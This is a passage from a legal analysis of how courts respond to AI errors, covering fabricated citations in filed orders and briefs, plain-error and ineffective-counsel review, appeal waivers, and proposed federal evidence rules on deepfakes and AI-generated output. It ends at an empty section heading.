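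Buchanan answered that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation in every paper she files, and that this matters most in a draft that a judge will sign. The argument is strong here because Torres's own lawyer filed the draft, but it is weaker as a general rule. If Bonar had written the order and Torres's lawyer had merely failed to look up the cases, Torres's lawyer would not have filed anything false. The court cited earlier decisions in which parties lost the right to challenge an order because they had not objected to its wording, so Torres would probably have lost even then. But Buchanan called the circumstances "highly unusual", and a later court could limit the ruling to lawyers who drafted the order themselves.

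AALRR, a California law firm, reads the ruling more broadly, to mean that lawyers are responsible if they rely on an opponent's source without verifying it. The Georgia Court of Appeals was more generous to the wife in *Shahid*. The husband's lawyer had cited the two fake cases in papers filed with the trial court, so the wife's side could have exposed them before the judge signed the order, but the appeals court canceled the order anyway.

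It makes sense to hold responsible whoever can most easily prevent the error. That is the lawyer who cites the case, but a court only has to consider the opponent's silence when that lawyer has failed. For an invented case, the opposing lawyer is a reasonable second choice, because looking up a case takes a minute and anyone answering a brief ought to read its main authorities. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), another California appeals court refused to make a lawyer who had filed fabricated quotations pay the other side's legal fees, partly because the other side had not noticed them either. It is harder to notice that a brief misdescribes a real case, so there is more reason to forgive an opponent who did not object.

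The judge is even better placed to catch the errors, with a research database, often a clerk, and a duty to know the law. But forfeiture has no consequences for the judge, because the order stands. The appeals court seems to have recognized this problem. Eight days after the ruling, it added a note about a state standard, in force since September 2025, under which judges who use generative AI should verify its output. The standard appears to apply only when judges or their staff use AI themselves, but the justices said that checking the citations in lawyers' proposed orders is equally important. They had already recommended new rules on the subject. Such rules might protect future litigants, but they did not help Torres.

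A litigant without a lawyer is the worst person to hold responsible for missing an AI error. In *McNeil v. United States* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court said it had never suggested that courts should excuse procedural mistakes in ordinary civil cases because a party had no lawyer. Taken strictly, that means a tenant could lose a home because the landlord's lawyer cited an invented precedent and the tenant did not catch it. Forfeiture saves work only if the party could have objected, and this tenant may not know that free lookup tools exist. Most appeals courts can excuse a forfeiture, and they should do so most readily for litigants without lawyers. The leniency should not extend to fabrications these litigants file themselves, since people without lawyers account for most of the entries on Charlotin's tracker.

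### Plain error

Defendants in federal criminal cases have a second chance. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Henderson v. United States* (2013), Justice Stephen Breyer described the normal rule, that appeals courts do not correct errors nobody raised at trial, and the exception in Rule 52(b) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure for a "plain error that affects substantial rights". The test for that exception comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Olano* (1993). Two alternate jurors had sat in on the deliberations in a loan-kickback trial, against the rules, and the defense had not objected. The Court held that an appeals court can correct such an error only if four things are true:

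1. There was an error, meaning a departure from a legal rule that the defendant had not waived.
2. The error is plain, meaning clear or obvious.
3. It affected the defendant's substantial rights, which in most cases means that it affected the outcome.
4. It seriously affects the fairness, integrity or public reputation of judicial proceedings.

Olano lost because he could not show that the alternates had influenced the verdict, so the Court never reached the question of reputation. The defendant must prove all four points, as Criminal Legal News explains in a report on a later case. This is very different from an ordinary appeal, in which the prosecution has to show that an error was harmless.

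Suppose that in a federal gun case, the prosecutor's sentencing memo cites an invented decision to argue that a pistol locked in the trunk of a car was possessed "in connection with" drugs the defendant sold from his house. Real decisions require a closer link between the gun and the drugs. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, finding such a connection can raise the recommended range from 41–51 months to 63–78 months. The defense lawyer doesn't object, and the judge cites the invented decision, finds the connection and imposes 65 months.

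The defendant can easily show an error here because the judge misapplied the guideline. If real decisions had supported the longer range, the range would have been correct despite the false citation, and the defendant would have had nothing worth correcting.

The error is also plain, because no lawyer could defend relying on a case that does not exist. An error is plain if the legal mistake is clear, even if nobody in the courtroom noticed it. In *Henderson* the Court held that the law need only be clear by the time of the appeal, even if it was unsettled at trial. If the prosecutor had cited a real decision and stretched its meaning, reasonable lawyers might disagree about what it stood for, in which case the error would not be plain. A misdescribed case is therefore harder to correct afterwards, as well as harder to catch in time.

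Defendants usually find it hardest to prove that the error affected the outcome. They must show a "reasonable probability" of a different result, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not." This is easy in the gun case, because the Supreme Court held in *Molina-Martinez v. United States* (2016) that a sentence imposed under the wrong range is usually enough by itself. It is much harder after a jury trial. In *Greer v. United States* (2021), a man convicted of having a gun as a felon argued that nobody had asked the jury whether he knew he was a felon. The Supreme Court had ruled after his trial that prosecutors must prove this. The justices said that felons ordinarily know they are felons, and that he had to show he would have offered evidence that he did not know. They also let appeals judges look at the whole record, including facts the jury never heard. A defendant whose judge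 relied on a fake case to admit one exhibit out of fifty would probably also fail to show a reasonable probability of a different result. The 15 percent chance in the robbery trial with the sharpened video would be borderline.

The requirement about the courts' reputation seems to fit fabricated authority well. Buchanan wrote that reliance on fake cases "erodes public confidence in our judicial system". In *Rosales-Mireles v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made the requirement easier to meet at sentencing. A probation officer had counted an old assault conviction twice, so the judge started from a range of 77 to 96 months instead of 70 to 87 and imposed 78. The Fifth Circuit agreed that this was a plain error that affected the outcome, but left the sentence alone because the mistake would not "shock the conscience". The Supreme Court held that this standard was too strict and that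 courts should ordinarily correct a wrong range, partly because a new sentencing hearing is far less burdensome than a new trial. The defendant in the gun case would therefore almost certainly get a new sentencing hearing.

After a trial, concern for the courts' reputation can also favor leaving the result alone. In *Johnson v. United States* (1997), a perjury case, the judge had decided a question that the jury should have decided, but the evidence on it was overwhelming and almost undisputed. The Supreme Court refused to correct the error and said that reversing such a conviction would damage the courts' reputation.

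The *Olano* test is an obstacle for anyone who wants courts to treat invented law as a special kind of wrong. A judge who cites an imaginary case embarrasses the courts even if the citation changed nothing, but an appeals court normally considers that embarrassment only after the defendant has shown an effect on the outcome. The Georgia justices avoided this problem in *Payne* by raising the citations themselves and relying on their inherent authority over proceedings. Federal judges have less freedom, because the Supreme Court held in *Bank of Nova Scotia v. United States* (1988) that they may not use their supervisory power to get around the harmless-error rule. The same reasoning would presumably apply to Rule 52(b). Civil litigants have even less protection, because federal appeals courts correct errors that nobody raised in their cases only in exceptional circumstances.

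### When the careless lawyer was one's own

A convicted defendant can also argue that the lawyer's failure to object itself violated the Sixth Amendment right to effective assistance of counsel. Under *Strickland*, the defendant must show that the lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness, and that there is a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors. Courts presume that the lawyer acted reasonably. In that case, David Washington, who had pleaded guilty to three murders in Florida, argued that his lawyer had done too little to prepare for the hearing that led to his death sentence, but he failed both parts of the test.

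"Reasonable probability" means the same under *Strickland* as in plain-error review, so a defendant who cannot show an effect on the outcome under *Olano* will usually fail under *Strickland* too. But a defendant who blames the lawyer can generally raise the claim after the appeal, with evidence that is not in the trial record, and does not have to show any damage to the courts' reputation.

Ten years ago, few judges would have called a lawyer incompetent for assuming that a prosecutor's cases existed. But *Strickland* measures lawyers by professional norms at the time of their work, and after more than two thousand known hallucination cases, a lawyer who did not look up the main authority against a client is hard to defend. The defendant would still have trouble proving that the error affected the outcome, because the judge might have reached the same result under real law if the lawyer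 had exposed the fake.

The best-known case about a defense lawyer's use of AI is that of Prakazrel "Pras" Michel, a member of the hip-hop group the Fugees. In April 2023 a jury in Washington, D.C., convicted him on ten counts. He had passed money from the Malaysian financier Low Taek Jho into Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, and later took part in secret lobbying for Low and the Chinese government. Michel's new lawyers asked for a new trial, alleging fourteen errors. One was that his trial lawyer, David Kenner, had used an experimental AI program to write the closing argument.

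A January 2024 hearing revealed that the defense team had asked the program for a "powerful, emotionally compelling closing argument" with lyrics from the Fugees' "Ghetto Superstar". The team had misattributed the song, which was Michel's solo hit. The program's draft also quoted "I'll Be Missing You", a Puff Daddy song. Kenner used part of the draft and told the jury that the Puff Daddy line was by the Fugees. He admitted at the hearing that he had not caught the mistake.

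In *United States v. Michel* (2024), Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia denied the motion. The AI-written passage contained general appeals for sympathy and a lyric, but did not discuss the evidence. Michel had not shown a reasonable probability that attributing the lyric correctly would have changed the verdict, so she did not need to decide whether a competent lawyer would have used the program.

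She was surely right about the lyric. The more serious complaint was that Kenner misunderstood the charges in his closing argument and ignored weaknesses in the prosecution's case. She rejected that too, finding that the arguments outside the AI passage reflected his own strategy. If a program had written the whole speech, the question would be much harder, because the harm would be the loss of whatever a lawyer who knew the case would have said. A defendant might then invoke *United States v. Cronic* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts presume harm if a lawyer entirely fails to test the prosecution's case. In *Burdine v. Johnson* (2001), the Fifth Circuit presumed harm because a lawyer had repeatedly slept during a murder trial. A lawyer who reads out a chatbot's speech without knowing the evidence is not much better than one who is asleep, but Kenner had questioned witnesses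 and built a defense theory.

The same opinion contains a good example of plain error. An FBI agent told the jury that people who gave Michel's money to the campaign were "straw donors", and called Michel's associates co-conspirators. Kollar-Kotelly held that the agent should not have used these terms, but Kenner had not objected. She found that the error did not affect the outcome, because evidence from seven donors, two accomplices and Michel himself largely confirmed the agent's account.

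Kollar-Kotelly sentenced Michel to 14 years in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that his lawyer, Peter Zeidenberg, called this "completely disproportionate to the offense". Michel appealed in December 2025. According to Complex's *Pras Michel Fights to Stay Free While Appealing 14-Year Federal Prison Sentence*, his lawyers asked for bail, arguing that trial errors and ineffective counsel could lead to a new trial. The appeals court seems not to have published a ruling on the appeal as of early December 2026.

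AI errors have also appeared in defense lawyers' appeal briefs. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee found inaccurate AI material in briefs challenging a prison sentence. Lawyers Mutual of Kentucky's *Sixth Circuit Signals Zero Tolerance for AI Hallucinations in Appellate Practice* reports that the court-appointed lawyer admitted using an AI tool sold by Westlaw, and that the court did not rule on the merits of the appeal. The court removed him from the case and refused to pay him, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

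This was much better for Farris than a *Strickland* claim would have been. The judges acted before ruling, so he did not have to prove that a competent brief would have won. If they had missed the errors and ruled against him, he would have needed to show a reasonable probability of winning with a better brief, as the Supreme Court required in *Smith v. Robbins* (2000).

Torres could not use *Strickland*, because the Sixth Amendment right to a lawyer covers only criminal cases. A civil client can generally only sue the lawyer for malpractice. Torres would have to prove that he would have won time with the dog, Kyra, if his lawyer had checked the citations, and he would still get only money.

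### Defendants who promised not to appeal

Most federal convictions come from guilty pleas, and plea agreements often include a waiver of the right to appeal, so plain error review does not normally help. The Supreme Court created an exception in June 2026 in the case of Munson Hunter, who had pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting wire fraud and waived his right to appeal. The judge sentenced him to 51 months in prison and ordered him, after his release, to take any mental-health medication his doctor prescribed. Hunter appealed the medication order, and the Fifth Circuit dismissed the appeal because of his waiver.

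In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hunter v. United States* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for eight of the nine justices that courts should not enforce a defendant's promise not to appeal if the result would be a miscarriage of justice. She defined that as letting stand a mistake that is obvious, "not one a judge could reasonably make", and serious enough to shake public confidence in the courts. Ordinary mistakes in applying sentencing law do not qualify. Kagan's examples included a sentence above the legal maximum, a sentence influenced by race, and one imposed without "some minimum of civilized procedure". The lawyers had discussed a judge who let an orangutan pick a sentence out of a hat, and she agreed that no waiver should protect that sentence. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the medication order met the standard.

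Hunter's case did not involve AI, but a judge who let a chatbot choose the number of months would be uncomfortably close to the orangutan, even if the number were sensible.

An invented case in a sentencing decision is harder to classify. No judge could reasonably rely on a decision that does not exist, and the public would be dismayed to hear of it. But in the gun case the result was a wrong guideline range, the kind of ordinary mistake Kagan excluded. Prosecutors would argue that the source of the mistake makes no difference. Kagan's main reason for the exception was that courts approve these agreements and so share responsibility for the sentences the agreements protect. That reason is stronger when the judge's own chambers invented the case than when a prosecutor's memo misled the judge. A defendant who gets past the waiver must still win the appeal, which also requires satisfying *Olano*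 if the defense lawyer never objected.

The ruling covers only promises not to appeal a sentence. Twelve days later, in a statement in *Jones v. United States*, Justice Sotomayor distinguished these from promises not to challenge a conviction or sentence in later proceedings.

Every federal appeals court also refuses to enforce an appeal waiver that resulted from a lawyer's ineffective assistance, and the Justice Department appears to preserve such claims in all its plea agreements. If a defense lawyer relied on a chatbot's invented account of the sentencing law and told a client to expect 20 years after a trial conviction when the real maximum was 10, the client could ask to withdraw the guilty plea. Under *Hill v. Lockhart* (1985), the client would have to show a reasonable probability that he would have gone to trial if given the right figure.

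## Deciding whether an exhibit is genuine

A lawyer can look up a citation to check that it is real, but nobody can check a voicemail that way. A person whose voice was faked may know that he never said the words but have no way to prove it. Courts decide early, and on little information, whether a jury may hear a disputed recording. The standard they use largely determines what an appeals court can correct later.

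### The low bar in Rule 901

Suppose a woman sues her former business partner for fraud and offers a voicemail in which he admits hiding money from her. He swears he never left it. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires her to produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the recording is what she says it is. Rule 901(b) lists ways to do that, and the first is testimony from a witness with knowledge. She can usually meet the requirement by testifying that the message arrived on her phone in March and that she heard his voice every working day for ten years.

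It is enough because Rule 104 divides decisions about evidence between judge and jury. Under Rule 104(a), the judge alone decides most questions of admissibility, and the party offering the evidence must show that the necessary facts are more likely true than not. Courts usually treat authenticity under Rule 104(b), which covers evidence that is relevant only if some other fact is true, as the voicemail is relevant only if the partner left it. Under *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the judge then decides only whether a jury could reasonably find that he did. A judge who doubts the voicemail would normally still let the jurors hear it, and they would decide whether it is real after the partner had cross-examined her and called any expert he could afford.

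A good deepfake can easily pass the test for authenticating an exhibit. Suppose a woman offers a fake voicemail as evidence. If she made it herself, she only has to lie on the stand. If somebody else made it and sent it to her, she can testify truthfully and still be wrong about whether it is genuine. Rule 902 treats newspapers, public records bearing an official seal and certain other items as authentic without any testimony.

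In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules, voted to seek public comment on a new version of Rule 104. The committee's chair, federal judge Jesse Furman (2026), explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the new text would spell out the more-likely-than-not standard, except where another rule provides otherwise. Rule 901(a) does, so the voicemail would have to meet the same low standard as before.

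### How well people and software spot fakes

Rule 901 depends on jurors being able to tell a real recording from a fake, or at least knowing when they can't. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University tested this by asking 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly worse than chance overall. They were at chance on images and audio, where they accepted too many fakes, and below chance on video and text, where they rejected too much genuine material. Legal training did not help, and participants were most confident about the kind of material they judged worst.

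How far people fall below chance depends on which items the researchers picked, and they picked only 28. Jurors also learn where a recording came from and who stands to gain from it. But a 2024 review of 56 studies put people's average accuracy at about 56 percent, so jurors can probably tell very little about whether a recording is genuine just by looking and listening.

Detection software often does better in the laboratory than in practice. In 2025, researchers led by Nuria Alina Chandra tested detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, the leading open-source detectors scored about 50 percent lower on video, 48 percent lower on audio and 45 percent lower on images than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as trained forensic analysts. Both the fakes and the detectors have changed since then, so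 these figures are a reason for caution about laboratory scores, not a ranking of current detectors.

Some people at the companies that build image and video generators expect detection to get harder. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a panel on deepfakes that opened the committee's meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material. Both have worked on the main alternative, which is to mark files with a watermark or a record of their origin, but Anderson said that each company runs its own watermarking system and that none will ever be completely reliable.

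Even a good detector can mislead a court that treats every flagged exhibit as fake. If 20 of 1,000 exhibits are fake, and a detector catches 90 percent of the fakes but wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine exhibits, it will flag 18 fakes and 49 genuine exhibits.

| | Fake | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

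Only 18 of the 67 flagged exhibits (27 percent) are fake. A judge who excluded every flagged exhibit would keep out 49 genuine ones along with the 18 fakes.

A flag means much more when there is already a reason for suspicion. A flag from this detector makes forgery more likely than not if the chance of forgery before the test was above about one in nineteen. Suppose phone records show no call from the partner on the day of the voicemail, and the judge therefore puts the chance of forgery at one half. A flag would raise it to about 95 percent, and a clean result would lower it to about 10 percent.

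### The draft rule for suspected deepfakes

The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) that would set a stricter test for exhibits the other side has good reason to doubt. The partner would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the voicemail, in whole or in part. If he did, the woman would have to persuade the judge that the voicemail was more likely genuine than not. Her testimony that she recognized his voice would not ordinarily be enough, because a fake can fool an honest witness. The partner would normally have to give notice of his challenge before trial. If the judge admitted the voicemail, the partner could still argue to the jury that it was fake.

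Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who drafts the committee's proposals as its reporter, has suggested listing the kinds of facts that could support a challenge. Brinsa reports that they include missing or odd metadata (the information a file stores about its own creation), inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits, an absent original file, gaps in the record of who held the item, audio glitches, the other side's known use of AI tools, and independent evidence that contradicts the item. Brinsa notes that at most two of the eight concern what anyone can see or hear in the exhibit, and that most of the others concern the file's history. The phone records would count as independent evidence. A detector's flag alone should not be enough for an exhibit that nobody had a reason to doubt, because jurors who understood the arithmetic could not reasonably treat a 27 percent chance as more likely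 than not.

The drawback is that the partner must make the first showing, usually without access to the woman's phone or the original file. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would make this step easier by requiring only a specific, articulable basis for believing that AI had generated or materially altered the exhibit. The woman would then have to prove that the voicemail was genuine, as under the committee's draft, and judges would routinely consider technical screening, the file's origin and expert help. This would help litigants who cannot afford a forensic expert before the judge agrees to look into the matter. But it would also make it easier to force an honest opponent to pay for an expert, so much would depend on how strictly judges interpreted "specific".

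### Evidence that AI openly produced

Draft Rule 901(c) concerns items that pass for something they are not. The committee's other proposal, Rule 707, concerns output known to come from AI, such as a report matching a face on a security video to a driver's license photo. Such a report can be authentic but wrong. If an expert witness relies on it, the judge must check its reliability under Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony. But if a police officer just runs the software and prints the result, Rule 702 does not clearly apply, and the defense cannot cross-examine the software.

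Under the May 2026 draft of Rule 707, a party offering such output without an expert would have to meet the standards for expert testimony. The output would have to help the jury, rest on sufficient data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the output, and would have to notify the other side. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate. If nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude the answer unless such tests make up for the lack of explanation.

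State courts have already decided similar questions without a special rule. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a Washington man accused of killing three people outside a bar in 2021 claimed self-defense. His lawyers offered a bystander's cellphone video that a videographer had sharpened with AI software. A prosecution expert testified that the new version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, so the software had supplied most of what the jury would see. Washington uses the *Frye* test, which requires a scientific method to be generally accepted in its field. Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the sharpened video because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the technique and because the video would confuse the jury. The jury could still see the original, which makes the ruling easier to defend. The case also shows that strict rules on AI evidence can work against the accused.

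In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a family trust dispute in upstate New York, an expert witness had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to check a damages calculation but could not recall what he had asked it. Judge Jonathan Schopf typed one investment question into Copilot on three court computers and got answers ranging from about $948,000 to a little over $951,000. A $3,000 difference would rarely change a verdict, but without the expert's question, the court could not have reproduced his check. Schopf rejected the calculation and ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that a judge should hold a *Frye* hearing before admitting it. Juries can also punish this kind of reliance without any new rule. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports on an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help write his report.

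### Why the committee has waited

In September 2025, California trial judge Victoria Kolakowski dismissed the whole of *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute, after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, had offered a video of a supposed witness with a blurred face and a flat voice, who repeated the same expressions every few seconds. In November she refused to reconsider, although the plaintiffs argued that she had suspected AI without proving it. In late 2025 Capra had found no reported decision on a deepfake offered in evidence, but California trial court orders do not normally appear in the law reports.

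*Mendones* is weak evidence that judges can manage without a new rule, because the fake was poor. It also involved a penalty, and a judge should be much surer that a video is fake before ending a lawsuit because of it than before excluding it.

The evidence has grown slightly since then. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed all federal trial-level judges. Of the 931 who replied, 15 had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, most of them only once. One judge described a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to a federal indictment. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication was revealed in open court when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the recordings, and there is no public evidence that a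 forensic examination caught them.

The survey is a fair measure of how often lawyers raise the issue, but it poorly reflects how often fakes reach a courtroom, because nobody challenges a fake that fools everyone. It also left out state courts. Brinsa reports that a Virginia state judge told Law.com that fabricated images have become common in family cases.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided that courts did not need a deepfake rule yet, because they had seen so few deepfakes. But it kept working on Rule 901(c) so that it could propose the rule quickly if courts began to see more. Furman reasoned that technology moves faster than rulemaking. The committee also declined to send the revised Rule 707 out for more public comment and chose to have technology experts examine both drafts in the fall.

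Rule 707 had drawn more opposition. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counted more than 70 written comments on the first version. Some commenters said the problem it addressed did not exist yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties, especially in criminal cases, already present AI output without experts. Most commenters thought the first draft's term "machine-generated" covered too much, and the committee replaced it with "artificial intelligence". Commenters also disagreed about whether to require an expert every time. Experts would be expensive in small cases, but without one, a defendant identified by facial recognition may have nobody to question about why the software picked his face.

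The October meeting settled neither question. Before the meeting, LCJ, a group that represents corporations and their defense lawyers, wrote in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* that the committee should evaluate whether the rules were necessary and how to keep them workable for companies. Brinsa reports that Rule 901(c) was still an unapproved working draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving toward shelving the project amid worries about the burden on lawyers and how to define AI.

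Waiting is easier to defend for deepfakes than for AI output. If Rule 901(c) is ready when convincing fakes start to appear in large numbers, the delay will have done little harm, and judges can already demand better proof of a suspicious recording. But if the civil liberties groups are right, unexplained AI results are already reaching juries, and keeping a draft rule in reserve doesn't help the defendants in those trials.

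### A dead man's words at sentencing

The best-known appeal over an AI exhibit involved a video that was openly presented as AI-generated. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI version of her brother, with his picture and voice, addressed the court in words she had written. The AI Pelkey explained that he had been recreated with AI and told Horcasitas that he believed in forgiveness. Judge Todd Lang replied, "I loved that AI," and called the forgiveness genuine. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, the maximum, although prosecutors had asked for nine and the defense for seven.

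In *State v. Horcasitas*, decided on 30 September 2026, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals affirmed the conviction but vacated the sentence. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, reports that Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, so the judges reviewed the video only for fundamental error, Arizona's version of plain error. The prosecution and the family of the victim, Pelkey, had argued that the video was clearly his sister's work and no different from other videos played at sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The court disagreed, because the video presented the sister's beliefs about what her brother would have said as his own words. The AI figure had also called itself "a true representation" of him, and the court wrote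 that "no disclaimer could cure that error". It did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the video.

The decision is a strong example of the influence reading of harmless error. The appeals court admitted that the record did not show exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but said there was "no question it played a role". The court did not ask whether Lang would have chosen ten and a half years anyway. It is also unclear whether the video hurt Horcasitas. The figure preached forgiveness, and Lang said he had not heard it ask for the maximum. The video may have pushed the sentence up by making Pelkey's death more vivid, and down through its message.

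The court was still right to order a new hearing. Lang had treated words written by the victim's grieving sister as evidence of the victim's character, and a judge cannot weigh a statement properly without knowing whose words it contains. Wales told 404 Media that she is prepared to read the same words herself. Lang or another judge may then impose the same sentence, but would do so knowing that Wales wrote them.

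Neither of the committee's drafts would have kept such a video out of federal court. The Federal Rules of Evidence, except those on privilege, do not apply at sentencing, and nobody claimed that the video was authentic footage.

### Real recordings called fake

Because AI can forge evidence, people can also claim that real evidence is fake, which lawyers call the *liar's dividend*. In *Huang v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers would not admit that recorded statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, were authentic, partly because Musk is often the subject of deepfakes. In 2023 the California judge found this argument deeply troubling because it would let any famous person disown anything said on camera. The judge tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath.

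The committee's notes on draft Rule 901(c) cite two decisions that courts can use against unsupported claims that evidence is fake. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states upheld a judge's refusal to let the defense show the jury how easily someone can fake a text message. Nothing linked the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge in New York undid a judgment for the defendant because the defense lawyer had told jurors, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". With *Lee* as precedent, a lawyer who tells a jury without evidence that a genuine video is AI-generated would risk having a favorable judgment undone.

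Canadian judges have similar guidance. The lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that the council tells judges to decide on the rest of the evidence, neither accepting a claim of fakery just because deepfake technology exists nor dismissing it without consideration. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

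In all these cases, someone made the claim out loud. A juror who silently decides that a real video looks wrong is much harder to deal with, and the Florida State experiment suggests this may be common. Making judges stricter about authenticity would not help, because the judge would already have admitted the video. An expert could explain the file's history to the jury, but the party with the genuine video would have to pay for that even if the other side had never questioned it.

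### What an appeals court can correct

When a party disputes whether a recording is genuine, an appeals court reviews the trial judge's ruling for abuse of discretion instead of deciding the question itself. Under Rule 103 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the losing party must first have objected at trial and given the specific ground or, if the judge excluded the exhibit, told the judge what it would have shown. Even if the ruling was wrong, the result stands if the error was harmless.

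For most deepfakes, the obstacle is the second step, showing that the judge made an error. Suppose the partner objects to the voicemail, the judge admits it because the woman recognized his voice, and the jury finds against him. On appeal, his only evidence that it is fake is his own denial. The judge made no error, because under Rule 901(a) a reasonable jury could have believed her. The appeals court therefore never considers harm, even though the voicemail may have been fake and may have decided the case.

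Draft Rule 901(c) would give the partner more grounds for appeal. If he had produced the phone records and the judge had still applied the ordinary low standard, that would be a legal error, which appeals courts correct readily. If the judge had applied the higher standard and wrongly found the voicemail genuine, the partner would have to show that the finding was clearly erroneous, which is difficult but possible. The rule would therefore matter most when someone was suspicious at the time.

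A wrongly excluded exhibit is easier to argue about on appeal, because both sides know what the jury missed. If a judge kept out a genuine video after a detector flagged it, the appeals court could compare the video with the evidence the jurors heard. A criminal defendant could also argue that the exclusion violated the constitutional right to present a defense, which the Supreme Court enforced in *Holmes v. South Carolina* (2006). If the court agreed, the prosecution would have to meet the stricter *Chapman* test. The defendant's argument would be weaker in a case like *Puloka*, where the jury could see the original footage and the judge excluded only what the software had added.

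When jurors wrongly disbelieve a genuine recording, an appeals court usually has no identifiable error to correct. Jurors give no reasons, and Rule 606(b) keeps them from supplying any later. If they acquit because they thought a real video was fake, the Constitution's ban on double jeopardy prevents the prosecution from appealing. A convicted defendant whose genuine alibi video they dismissed can argue that the remaining evidence was too weak to convict, but courts will assume the jury was entitled to disbelieve the video. The defendant's best hope is to return to the trial court with new proof that the video is real. The partner with the fake voicemail would likewise have to return there with new proof that the voicemail is fake.

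## When the falsity comes to light after judgment

In the robbery trial, the defense knew that software had sharpened the video and objected. Suppose instead that nobody mentioned the software. A police officer told the jurors that the camera had recorded the sharp face they saw, the defense lawyer believed it, and the jury convicted. Two years later, after the appeal has failed, the shop owner finds the camera's original file, where the face is a blur. The other evidence is unchanged, and judges still see an 85 percent chance that the jury would have convicted without the video. Whether the defendant gets a new trial depends mostly on who knew about the software and how quickly he acts.

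### Why a finished case is hard to reopen

Lawyers call the interest in leaving a finished case alone *finality*. People rely on judgments when they remarry after a divorce or move into a foreclosed house they bought. A second trial may also be less accurate than the first. When Hawaiʻi's highest court ordered a new trial for Daniel Granillo in July 2026, the complainant faced the prospect of describing again what happened to her on a night in May 1989. And if losing parties could always come back with better evidence, they would have less reason to look for it before trial.

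Companies keep releasing new versions of detection software. If each new version let the losing party reopen a case about a recording, these cases would never end.

Finality harms people whom juries convicted on bad evidence, because it protects their convictions as much as sound ones. Justice Sotomayor (2024), in *McCrory v. Alabama*, counted 3,545 people exonerated since 1989, and more than 1,000 of their convictions rested partly on forensic evidence now known to be false or misleading.

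### The ordinary test for new evidence

Rule 33 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets a judge grant a new trial because of newly discovered evidence. In *United States v. Anderson* (2003), the federal appeals court for Ohio and neighboring states required a defendant to show four things about the evidence:

1. The defense discovered it only after trial.
2. The defense could not have discovered it earlier with due diligence.
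3. It is material, and does more than repeat other evidence or attack a witness's credibility.
4. It would likely produce an acquittal at a new trial.

The defendant has three years from the verdict to move for a new trial based on newly discovered evidence. A motion on any other ground is due within 14 days. The appeals court for Pennsylvania and New Jersey stressed in *United States v. Cvjeticanin* that the outcome can therefore depend on whether the judge accepts that the evidence is new.

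The robbery defendant is within the three-year limit. Prosecutors would argue that he was not diligent, because his lawyer could have asked for the original file before trial. He would need a good answer, such as a police statement that the sharp version was the original. Even with one, he would lose on the last requirement, because a 15 percent chance of a different result falls far short of a likely acquittal.

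That figure may be too low, because it assumes a trial with no video. At a real retrial, the defense could show the jurors where the face in the police's main exhibit came from, and some of them would start to doubt the shop assistant's identification too. Suppose this cuts the chance of conviction to 70 percent. The man still loses under Rule 33, and his chance of acquittal is below 30 percent because some juries would fail to agree.

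### When the state knew

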